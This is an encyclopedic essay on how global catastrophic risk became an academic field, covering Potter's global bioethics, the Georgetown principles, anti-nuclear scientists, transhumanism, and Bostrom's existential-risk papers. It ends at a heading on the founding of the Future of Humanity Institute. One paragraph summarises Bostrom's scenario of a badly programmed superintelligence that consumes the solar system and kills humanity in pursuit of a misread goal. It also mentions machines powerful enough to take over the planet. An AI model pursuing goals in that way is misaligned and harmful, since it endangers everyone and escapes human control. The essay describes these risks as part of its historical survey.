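# Global catastrophic risk as an academic field: its first institutions, their scope, and how they differed from bioethics

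## Bioethics and the study of human extinction before 2000

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. It became a separate university subject in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, where a small staff began to study events that could end human life or ruin civilisation. Its philosophers also wrote about human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities above the normal range. Enhancement is a standard subject of bioethics, so an outsider could reasonably have taken the institute for a bioethics centre with unusual research interests.

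One of the people who named bioethics wanted it to be a science of human survival, but most of those who adopted the name used it for other work.

### The basic terms

Nobody has fixed a threshold for how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) apply the term to risks that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, is a fair example.

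An existential risk is worse because humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The usual wording comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify, as would a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovered. The 1918 pandemic does not qualify, because the world recovered.

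Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, biological research and biotechnology. A typical question is whether doctors may switch off the ventilator of a patient who will never wake. Bioethicists mostly work in medical schools or serve on ethics committees and councils that advise governments.

"Biopolitics" has two senses with little in common. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word in the 1970s for the government of populations as living beings. A state that counts births, runs vaccination campaigns and tries to reduce infant mortality practises biopolitics in this sense. The American sociologist James Hughes uses it for the political contest over altering human biology, such as a parliamentary fight over whether to ban human cloning.

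### Potter's science of survival

Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, traces the word "bioethics" to the German writer Fritz Jahr, who used it in a 1927 article on people's ethical relations to animals and plants. Its modern use began in 1970 with Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher at the University of Wisconsin. Potter (1970), in *Bioethics, the Science of Survival*, argued that ethical values are inseparable from biological facts. He said people needed an ethic for land, wildlife, population and consumption, and that any system of values should be tested by whether the whole ecosystem survived. The new science would be based on biology, with the social sciences and philosophy supplying what biology lacked. Potter wanted it to yield "knowledge of how to use knowledge".

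Ten Have, in *Medical Ethics*, explains how this came out of a cancer laboratory. Many cancers come from smoking or from carcinogens in the environment, so teaching a population to live differently achieves much more than a new drug that helps some patients for a while. Potter drew the broader conclusion that medicine's habit of looking at one patient at a time was too narrow for the problems that mattered most. He came to regret the years he had spent on cancer instead of those problems, which he listed as six P's: population, peace, pollution, poverty, politics and progress.

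Medical ethicists soon took over the word "bioethics" for their own work, and in 1988 Potter renamed his version "global bioethics". As ten Have reads him, "global" meant both that the new ethics would cover the whole planet and that it would unite medical and ecological questions.

Potter and Potter (1995) summarise Potter's aims in *Global Bioethics*, published in the physicians' journal *Medicine and Global Survival*. They define survival as postponing death for an individual, extinction for a species, and, for a civilisation, a collapse that they treat as inevitable. They then ask whether a decent civilisation could rise again after a crash. Extinction and collapse without recovery are both cases of what Bostrom would later call existential risk, so Potter was considering much of the subject before it had that name.

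The essay distinguishes five kinds of survival. Mere survival is the life of hunters and gatherers, without cities or libraries, which the essay describes rather favourably. Miserable survival is life under disease, war or hunger. Idealistic survival is a goal on whose details people disagree, though people in every culture want to be rid of parasites and malnutrition. Irresponsible survival is the high consumption of the rich countries, which cannot last; the main example is the American commuter alone in a car. The goal is acceptable survival, a life that can continue in the long term with dignity, rights and health for everyone, and with limits on human fertility.

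In 1970 Potter worried about the quality of life over the next three decades, but in 1995 he and his co-author looked to the year 3000 and beyond. They asked whether "sustainable development" in the twenty-first century would rule out survival to the twenty-fifth. They wanted to replace the phrase with "sustainable survival", because most people took "development" to mean economic growth.

Potter also saw a conflict in health care between the quality of life and the sanctity of human life, and another in "earth care" between the quality of the environment and the sanctity of the dollar. Where consensus was impossible, he wanted moral force, political force or both to make the side claiming sanctity give way. He thought people should stop trying to preserve every human life whatever the consequences, and he asked governments to promote voluntary limits on births.

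Potter called this a science, but it offered little method. "Acceptable" meant acceptable to a universal sense of right and good, which leaves open how anyone would find out what that sense requires. Sorting kinds of survival also doesn't help distinguish likely disasters from unlikely ones. Still, Potter had raised the question of human survival, and American physicians returned to it in 2025, when the *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted an issue to health care and human extinction.

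### The Georgetown model

Warren Reich (1995), in *The Word "Bioethics"*, says the term "bioethics" had a "bilocated birth" in 1970 and 1971, under Potter in Wisconsin and under the physician André Hellegers at Georgetown University in Washington. The memoir *Van Rensselaer Potter* credits Potter with coining and publishing the term first, but treats this as much less important than the difference in what the two groups meant by it.

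At Georgetown, bioethics meant the moral problems of clinical practice and research. The field already existed in outline, but the Hastings Center, a research institute founded in 1969, had been calling it "society, ethics, and the life sciences", a name that *Ethics and Policymaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as unwieldy. Georgetown opened its Kennedy Institute in 1971, and by 1978, according to ten Have, more than 1,500 American colleges offered courses in bioethics.

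Potter was a little unfair in thinking that these people had simply renamed medical ethics. Ten Have describes two real changes in the second half of the twentieth century. Discussion moved beyond the good conduct of doctors to questions such as when to stop treatment and who should get scarce resources, and doctors were no longer the only people answering them. Potter granted that the new field was broader than medical ethics, but complained that it still focused on the individual patient and the short-term effects of a technology.

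The scholars around Hellegers, rather than Hellegers himself, built the narrower model of bioethics at Georgetown. Reich confirmed that the two camps had clashed from early on, but he was surprised to find that Hellegers, Georgetown's founder, had proposed a global approach much closer to Potter's than historians had supposed.

Its best-known product is a set of four principles. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, both of whom appear among the institute's scholars in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *KIE History*, published them in 1979 in a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*:

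- Autonomy: respect the decisions of people who are able to decide, which means explaining a treatment and asking for consent before giving it.
- Beneficence: act for the patient's good.
- Non-maleficence: do not harm the patient.
- Justice: distribute benefits, costs and risks fairly, whether these are hospital beds, donor organs or the dangers of taking part in an experiment.

None of the four principles outranks the others. Each is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case. If a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, beneficence favours giving the blood and autonomy favours withholding it. Most bioethicists would let a competent adult refuse, but most would not let her refuse on behalf of her two-year-old son.

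Public bodies used a version of the scheme from the beginning. In 1972 American newspapers reported that the Public Health Service had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for forty years to study how the disease progressed. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission on research with human subjects. The commission's Belmont Report, which Beauchamp helped to draft while he was writing the textbook, pairs each of three principles with a procedure. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent. Beneficence, which here includes doing no harm, requires them to weigh risks against benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. Review boards in universities and hospitals check that proposed experiments meet these requirements before the research begins.

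Hospital ethics committees do something similar for treatment. They spread in the United States after 1976, when the Supreme Court of New Jersey gave one a role in deciding whether to switch off the ventilator of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state. France set up a permanent national ethics committee in 1983, and other countries followed.

Georgetown's meaning of "bioethics" probably prevailed in good part because committees needed guidance on medical and research decisions, whereas none was waiting for Potter's answer. Hospitals and research funders had to make these decisions by a certain date, some of them under legal compulsion, and four principles gave a mixed group of doctors, lawyers and clergy a common language for doing so.

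The four principles of bioethics are hard to apply to human extinction. Autonomy requires someone who can consent or refuse, and most of the people whom extinction would deprive of a life do not exist yet. Beneficence and non-maleficence, as hospitals use them, describe what a clinician owes to the patient being treated. Some philosophers extended justice to fairness between generations, but a theory of how to share things among generations does not settle whether there ought to be later generations at all. A bioethicist in 1985 could have taken up that question without breaking any rule of the discipline, but the work never required it.

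### Scientists and physicians against catastrophe

The people who worked on catastrophe in these decades were mostly natural scientists and doctors. They came to it late, partly because the idea of human extinction is recent. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian distinguishes extinction, which has no purpose and leaves the universe to carry on without us, from religious apocalypse, which has a purpose and is usually followed by some kind of conscious life. Another, more practical reason, according to Beard and Torres (2024) in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, is that before the second half of the twentieth century scientists had not agreed on any mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running down of the universe.

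Some of the scientists behind the first atomic bomb tests wondered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They soon dismissed the idea, but the worry about war lasted. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago who helped with a June 1945 report that predicted a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The group then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after Hiroshima. They aimed it at the public because they believed public pressure keeps politicians responsible.

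In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of one of these scientists, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight for the cover. The hands first moved in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the editor set them to three minutes. The Doomsday Clock has moved with events since then, including to two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bombs, and to seventeen in 1991, when the Cold War ended. The setting expresses the judgement of the people who choose it and is not a calculated probability.

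Other scientists tried to reach governments more directly. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might wipe out humanity. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with laying groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

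A separate literature, to which Potter belonged by temperament, dealt with the environment. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described how pesticides build up in plants and animals, and ranked this contamination alongside nuclear war as the central problem of the age. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned that hundreds of millions could starve. *The Limits to Growth*, which the Club of Rome published in 1972, used a single world model to project population, consumption, environmental damage and technology. It concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends did not change.

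The theory of nuclear winter combined nuclear and environmental fears in the early 1980s. According to the theory, nuclear weapons would set cities alight, and the firestorms would lift soot into the stratosphere. The soot would block sunlight, cooling the ground and causing harvests to fail across the world, including in countries that no bomb had hit. Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled this in the journal *Science* in 1983. The idea had gained plausibility from a 1980 paper in which Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs in much the same way.

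Critics attacked both the science and the way Sagan publicised it. The models looked primitive even at the time, and scientists still disagree about how much a limited war would cool the planet. Sagan had also warned of a "real possibility" of human extinction in a Sunday newspaper supplement before the paper was published. Beard and Bronson nonetheless think that scientific concern about extinction may have influenced world policy more directly in this case than in any other. They link the research to opposition to Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan, to the Soviet pause in nuclear tests in 1985 and to the later arms treaties, and they cite Mikhail Gorbachev, who told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. Gorbachev's remark is weak evidence because it was a diplomatic compliment, and Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when she co-wrote this history. It seems safe to say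 that the research reached both governments, but nobody knows how many warheads it removed.

American and Soviet physicians founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980. It argued that no health service could cope with the casualties of a nuclear war, so preventing one was part of a doctor's duty. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, a writer in the *British Medical Journal* suggested that IPPNW take on all threats to global security.

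Kellis finds that both forms of bioethics stayed apart from this movement. That seems right for the Georgetown model but needs qualifying for Potter. IPPNW's archive includes the journal that published the 1995 essay, which proposed acceptable survival as the journal's agenda. Potter and the anti-nuclear physicians knew of each other, though neither had much influence on the bioethics that hospitals practised.

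Beard and Torres point out that the scientists' approach suited a single shock with a short chain of causes, as in nuclear winter, but was less suited to dangers that make one another worse. Many of these scientists also opposed measures to limit the harm from a disaster, such as civil defence, because they doubted the measures would work and feared that protection would make governments more willing to take the risk. This makes sense as a campaigning position, but it kept them from asking how people might survive and rebuild.

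### John Leslie and the missing field

A few authors did look at many dangers together. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for science fiction, surveyed them in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). The most philosophical attempt was *The End of the World* (1996) by John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph. Leslie covered nuclear and biological war, disease, asteroids, climate damage, and hazards from future technology and physics experiments. He also devoted a chapter to why anyone should prolong human history. He estimated the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30 percent.

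Part of Leslie's pessimism came from the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised and Leslie developed. The argument uses no evidence about particular threats, such as bombs or viruses. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that someone initially thinks the smaller total is only 1 percent likely. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If this person counts as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of being roughly the 100-billionth is a thousand times greater under the smaller total. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, therefore multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by a thousand, which makes the smaller total about 91 percent likely.

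Most people who encounter this argument think it is flawed, but they disagree about where the flaw lies. Its weak point is the assumption of a random draw, because it is unclear why a person alive now should count as a sample from a group that includes people not yet born. Bostrom thought the reasoning might be sound in theory but denied that its conditions hold in the actual case. Leslie's survey of the causes of extinction had a longer influence than the argument. Beard and Torres name Leslie among the main forerunners of existential risk studies and see the same cause-by-cause method in Bostrom's work.

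Academic philosophers had touched on human extinction before. Derek Parfit, at Oxford, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third outcomes is much greater than the difference between the first and second. In 1983 John Somerville founded a society of philosophers against nuclear "omnicide". Neither the book nor the society led to a research programme on extinction in general.

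Beard and Torres write that earlier work tended to address specific threats, though Leslie and *The Limits to Growth* are major exceptions. But nobody had built a discipline for studying human extinction. Physicists who attended Pugwash meetings still worked in physics departments, and doctors in IPPNW still worked in hospitals. Bioethics by then had institutes, textbooks, degree courses and a steady demand for its advice. A graduate student in 1999 who wanted to compare the danger from comets with the danger from engineered viruses would have had trouble finding a supervisor.

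## 1998–2005: transhumanism, the dispute over human enhancement, and the idea of existential risk

Nick Bostrom developed the idea of existential risk while he was helping to lead a movement for human enhancement. Its members, who called themselves transhumanists, thought people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human biological limits, including those on memory, intelligence and lifespan. Their opponents, the bioconservatives, wanted governments to restrict or ban technologies that alter human nature. Bostrom argued with them while he was also writing about extinction, and the two subjects overlap.

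### The World Transhumanist Association

Modern transhumanism developed among Californian futurists. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom credits its first definition to Max More, a British immigrant to California who co-founded *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. On the institute's email list, people discussed freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, and nanotechnology, by which they meant building machines atom by atom. The group leaned libertarian. Bostrom recalls that the messages varied widely in quality, but the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

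Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce wanted a more respectable form of transhumanism. On 2 February 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, sent fellow transhumanists an email, *Announcement* (1998), about a new World Transhumanist Association. Its aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". From the start, the association also planned to inform the public of the benefits, "but also the risks", of the technologies involved.

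By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It also had an online journal, first called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published Bostrom's paper on existential risks in March 2002, while he was teaching at Yale. The journal was peer-reviewed, but it belonged to the transhumanist movement. Bostrom had tried out the paper in a talk in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, which the institute posted soon afterward, he invited comments on a "beefed-up" written version of the talk. The idea's first audience was therefore mostly people who hoped to see the dangerous technologies built.

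### The bioconservative case

On 28 November 2001, President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics by executive order. Its chairman, Leon Kass of the University of Chicago, had trained as a physician and biochemist. After more than sixteen months of work, the Council published *Beyond Therapy* (2003), on uses of biotechnology that go beyond treating disease. The Council considered testing embryos, choosing a child's sex, changing children's behaviour, building muscle, slowing ageing, brightening mood and blunting painful memories.

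The New Atlantis (2004) observed that the Council weighed the pros and cons of each technique and also examined the aspirations that people hoped to satisfy with it. For example, a man who witnesses a murder might take a drug so that the memory will not haunt him. The Council worried that, even if the drug worked perfectly and had no side effects, he would come to think of the murder as more tolerable than it was. No clinical trial would detect that harm. The Council therefore thought that the familiar questions of medical ethics, about safety, consent and fair access, left out some of what mattered most.

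Kass went further in his own writing, arguing that people should respect their given nature as a gift, and that turning a man into more than a man might dehumanise him just as turning him into a cockroach would. He thought full technical mastery over human nature would end in mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, with man as "a contented cow". He also defended what he called the wisdom of repugnance. He granted that disgust is not an argument, but thought that in crucial cases it expresses a truth people cannot fully put into words.

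The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, another member of the Council, worried more about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that liberal democracy depends on something that all humans share and that entitles them to equal respect, which he called "Factor X" but did not define. If some people altered themselves enough to lose it, or to think they had outgrown it, the basis of equal rights might be lost too. In 2004 he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Bostrom replied in *Transhumanism* (2004) that the idea's only real danger was that people on the left and the right might prefer it to Fukuyama's alternative.

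In a 2002 law journal article, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for a treaty that would make human cloning and inheritable genetic changes crimes against humanity. They feared that a new posthuman species would regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary humans would strike first. Like Bostrom in his paper of the same year, these bioethicists based their argument on the survival of the species, but they drew the opposite conclusion about enhancement.

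### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom replied to all of them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), published in the journal *Bioethics*. An anthology later included it as one of the best papers the journal had published in two decades, so bioethicists did not treat Bostrom as an outsider.

Bostrom used "posthuman" to mean a being whose healthy lifespan or mental powers go far beyond those of any present human. He separated the fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading from the fear that posthumans would attack everyone else. Kass had appealed to nature's gifts, and Bostrom replied that these include cancer, malaria and dementia, as well as the human tendency to murder and rape. He also denied that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a favourite bioconservative warning, has anything to do with enhancement, since most of its inhabitants have been deliberately crippled by the state and are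 less capable than people today. Bostrom concluded that citizens should defend their freedom to choose against governments rather than ask governments for bans.

Bostrom answered Fukuyama by distinguishing two meanings of dignity. The first is moral status, a right to basic respect. Western societies have already extended it to women, non-white people and men without property, and those who had it before did not lose it. Bostrom saw no reason why posthumans could not have it too. The second is excellence of character, which people already have in very different degrees and posthumans might have more of.

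On violence, Bostrom noted that the tallest 90 percent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest tenth and show no sign of doing so. The height example doesn't settle the question, because majorities have often attacked minorities of a different race or religion. The risk therefore depends largely on whether enhancement would divide people as height does or as race has. Bostrom expected it to be like height, with differently modified people forming a continuum.

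He made an exception for beings so powerful that one or a few of them could take over the planet. He thought superintelligent machines might raise this problem within a few decades, and wrote that their programmers should have to make a strong case that launching such a machine was safer than the alternative. His liberal view of enhancement did not extend to choices by one person that could ruin everybody, and his work on existential risk began with such choices.

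The reply is weakest against Kass's worry about meaning. If the harm lies in what people come to want, leaving the choice to individuals does not prevent it. Bostrom partly conceded this in his history of the movement, advising transhumanists to be more sensitive to the subtle values that technology might erode. The argument over dignity went on for years. A critic complained in *Commentary on Bostrom*, published in The New Atlantis, that Bostrom drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity but left out Kolnai's warnings against just such a posthuman world.

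### Hughes's map of biopolitics

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association after a meeting with Bostrom in 2001. He thought the dispute over enhancement was at least as much political as ethical. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) starts from the two axes on which political scientists commonly place parties, one economic (taxes, unions and the welfare state) and one cultural (religion, nationalism, sexual freedom and minority rights). Hughes added a third, which he called biopolitics, with transhumanists at one end and "bio-Luddites" at the other. A person's position on the first two axes would not determine their position on the third, so there are eight combinations of extremes instead of four.

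Hughes's best evidence of a left-right alliance was a petition from March 2002. Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against biotechnology, collected more than a hundred signatures for it from bioethicists and progressive activists. The petition implicitly endorsed a Republican-backed bill to make medical research with cloned embryos a crime. Supporters of the research then phoned the signatories and, by Hughes's account, found many who did not know they had endorsed the bill. This makes the petition weaker evidence of an alliance.

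Hughes was harsh about bioethicists. He wrote that "Bioethics is proto-biopolitics," meaning that its experts would turn out to be partisans. He suggested that they stirred up fear of cloning because nobody would pay for conferences on a harmless technique. He gave no evidence about their motives, though Bush's choice of Kass showed that a president could use an ethics council to advance a political position.

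He also told libertarian transhumanists that they needed the state, because nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI could all cause catastrophes, and no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. Max More had already moved away from libertarianism because of this worry. Hughes wanted governments to regulate enhancement for safety and to pay for it through national health insurance. He expanded the case in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), arguing against Kass and Fukuyama as well as the enthusiasts who wanted no limits.

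In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a non-profit think tank. By its own description, it promotes public understanding of technologies such as human enhancement and promotes policies for their safe and equitable use. Hughes and Bostrom were thus running an advocacy group a year before Bostrom set up the institute at Oxford.

Hughes (2020) concedes in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* that the third axis did not last, because attitudes to science have largely merged with the cultural axis, in line with education and party. He thinks the map still describes intellectuals well enough, but that voters have not come to divide along the same lines.

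### The 2002 paper

Bostrom first sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and it is either endurable, meaning its victims can recover, or terminal, meaning they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, and "terminal" here covers a permanent loss of potential as well as death.

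He divided them into four classes, with names that partly come from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. A terrorist might release microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere.
- Crunches: people live on but can never develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after earlier generations had burned the easily mined coal and oil, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild.
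- Shrieks: a posthuman world arrives but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. The first human mind copied into a computer might improve itself so fast that it took power and arranged everything to suit itself.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. Competition might favour minds that spend nothing on play, until play disappears and perhaps consciousness with it.

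Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the chance that the world is a computer simulation that somebody will switch off third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, ahead of engineered viruses and well ahead of asteroids.

The passage on superintelligence is only a paragraph long. The makers of the first superintelligent system might give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, perhaps by mistaking a means for an end. For example, they might ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine could do this without malice. Superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, where it may carry out faulty goals or the private values of its owner.

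Yet Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, before nanotechnology. He doubted that any ban on a profitable technology would hold, so he recommended "differential technological development", which meant influencing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that once they had it, it could help them defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

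He estimated the overall chance of an existential disaster to be at least 25 percent. He had not calculated this figure and called it a subjective opinion. Little in his argument depends on it, because he thought that even a 1 percent chance would deserve serious attention.

Bostrom's resulting rule, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Maxipok favours a policy that would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 81 percent over one that would leave it at 80 but make everyone richer if things went well. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, since other moral aims exist, and distinguished it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction entirely, so the worst case is always much the same, and maximin would imply that people should enjoy themselves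 while they can.

He therefore thought that if a country refused to regulate a form of nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion and pressure had failed, other states would have a duty to use force, even pre-emptively.

### Why the classes need a posthuman future

Bostrom's definitions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers all refer to posthumanity. If humanity lived for another million years in peace and good health with the technology of 2002, Potter would probably have called that acceptable survival, but by Bostrom's definitions it would be a crunch. His list of crunches includes "technological arrest" even where nobody is to blame for it. He used the same definition to defend technology against the charge that it causes most existential risk. Without technology, he wrote, the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, but that follows only because he counted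 the failure to develop technology as a disaster.

Bostrom's idea of a crunch bears on the dispute over enhancement. One of his examples is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance to stop progress permanently. A permanent worldwide ban on changing human nature would have much the same effect. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he wrote that closing off all such change forever "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Bioconservatives regarded a ban as protecting humanity, but they were asking for laws, which later parliaments can repeal, so their actual proposals lacked the permanence that would make a ban an existential catastrophe.

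Transhumanists also had special reasons to fear ordinary extinction. Those who expected much longer and better lives, spread over many stars, had far more to lose than people who expected the future to resemble the present. The technologies that could bring such lives were also among those Bostrom ranked as most dangerous. Some transhumanists also hoped to live to see this future themselves. Bostrom considered whether an eighty-year delay would count as a shriek, because almost everyone then alive would die before seeing the result, but he left the question open.

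Beard and Torres describe the first phase of existential risk studies as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and critics later charged that the transhumanist aims persisted under the name of risk. However, a person can worry about sudden extinction, which Bostrom had called a "bang", without caring about posthumans. Bostrom's 2013 paper replaced his old classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. It defined them in relation to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. The new scheme remained close to transhumanism, because he expected a mature civilisation to be able to redesign human biology and build artificial minds.

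### "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to show how much would be lost in an existential disaster. He began with a different loss, the one caused by delay in using the energy of stars that now shine on empty space. A civilisation that could capture this energy could use it to support worthwhile lives.

He then estimated how many lives each century of delay would forgo. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that, with advanced technology, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes roughly 10³⁸ lives. Even without simulated minds, assuming 10¹⁰ biological people around each star gives a loss of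 more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed in developing technology, even though their view seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human decisions might delay the settlement of space by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of settling space at all by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, which is one percent of that time.

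Bostrom coined the phrase in his title, "astronomical waste", for the loss from delay. Later writers usually apply it to the loss from extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in an online reference work for effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good.

### A hundred million lives

The 2013 paper contains a more modest version of the sum, with no space travel and no simulated minds. Bostrom supposed that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. With lives of about a hundred years:

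10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that someone lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A reduction too small for anyone to measure is worth as much, on this reckoning, as saving a hundred million people.

Bostrom's main stated premises were that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up (so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one), and that the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it or whether that person already exists. His argument also requires people to act on expected value even when it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake, which many find hard to accept.

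The gain is 10¹⁶ lives only if humanity, having escaped this catastrophe, also lasts the full billion years. If it instead runs a 1 percent risk of extinction in every later century, it can expect to last about a hundred centuries, which at a billion lives per century makes 10¹¹ lives. The same reduction in risk would then be worth 1,000 lives, which a good malaria charity could hope to match. Bostrom knew that the chance of later ruin mattered, but thought it might be very low once humanity had safely reached technological maturity.

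The main objection is that failing to create people harms no one, so the 10¹⁶ future people who would never exist if humanity died out would lose nothing. Philosophers call this kind of view "person-affecting" because it holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who would exist anyway. In 2003 Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years of life for each of some six billion people. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be equivalent to saving 60 of them from an early death, instead of a hundred million people. He accepted that someone with this view could reasonably place extinction alongside poverty and disease.

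Bostrom replied that people now alive might themselves live into the long future. If there is even a 1 percent chance that medicine will halt ageing in time, their own expected loss could be astronomical. This distinctly transhumanist reply changes the conclusion, because people who hope to be rescued from old age cannot wait ten million years. Bostrom agreed that they would have to balance safety against speed.

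The objection raises a problem of its own. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes which people will exist later. A policy that wrecked the climate of the year 2400 would leave hardly anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been, since without it different people would have lived. Most people are sure that something is wrong with such a policy, but it is hard to explain why on a strict person-affecting view.

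In 2013 Bostrom added reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on counting possible people. One came from the philosopher Robert Adams, who regarded the human future as a shared project that deserves loyalty. People may also owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. And since nobody can be sure what is ultimately valuable, it makes sense to keep humanity going until it understands the question better. These are good reasons, but the figure of a hundred million does not follow from them. Someone who rejects the premise about future people can still think extinction would be terrible without agreeing that preventing it outranks every other cause.

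### Rees and Posner

Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, had no interest in posthumans but became alarmed about the future of civilisation. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave it no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He worried especially that biotechnology would let a small group, or one careless laboratory, do damage that had once required an army. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review, draws on Rees for the dangers of accidents and unintended effects in science, such as technologies that speed up environmental destruction. Rees later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

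The American federal judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe* (2004). One example was a particle accelerator on Long Island, which a few people feared might produce a strange form of matter that would consume the planet. Posner valued the loss from human extinction at 600 trillion dollars, which he thought conservative. If the accelerator had a one in ten million chance of causing extinction each year, its expected cost was 60 million dollars a year, and he argued that the value of the research should be weighed against that cost. He proposed a federal board to review such experiments before they began.

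## 2005–2008: how the Future of Humanity Institute began at Oxford

Rees and Posner both wrote about catastrophe while holding other jobs. In early 2005, Bostrom had only a British Academy fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which ended that year. He could hire people to work on the subject because a computer entrepreneur gave the university a very large sum.

### James Martin's gift

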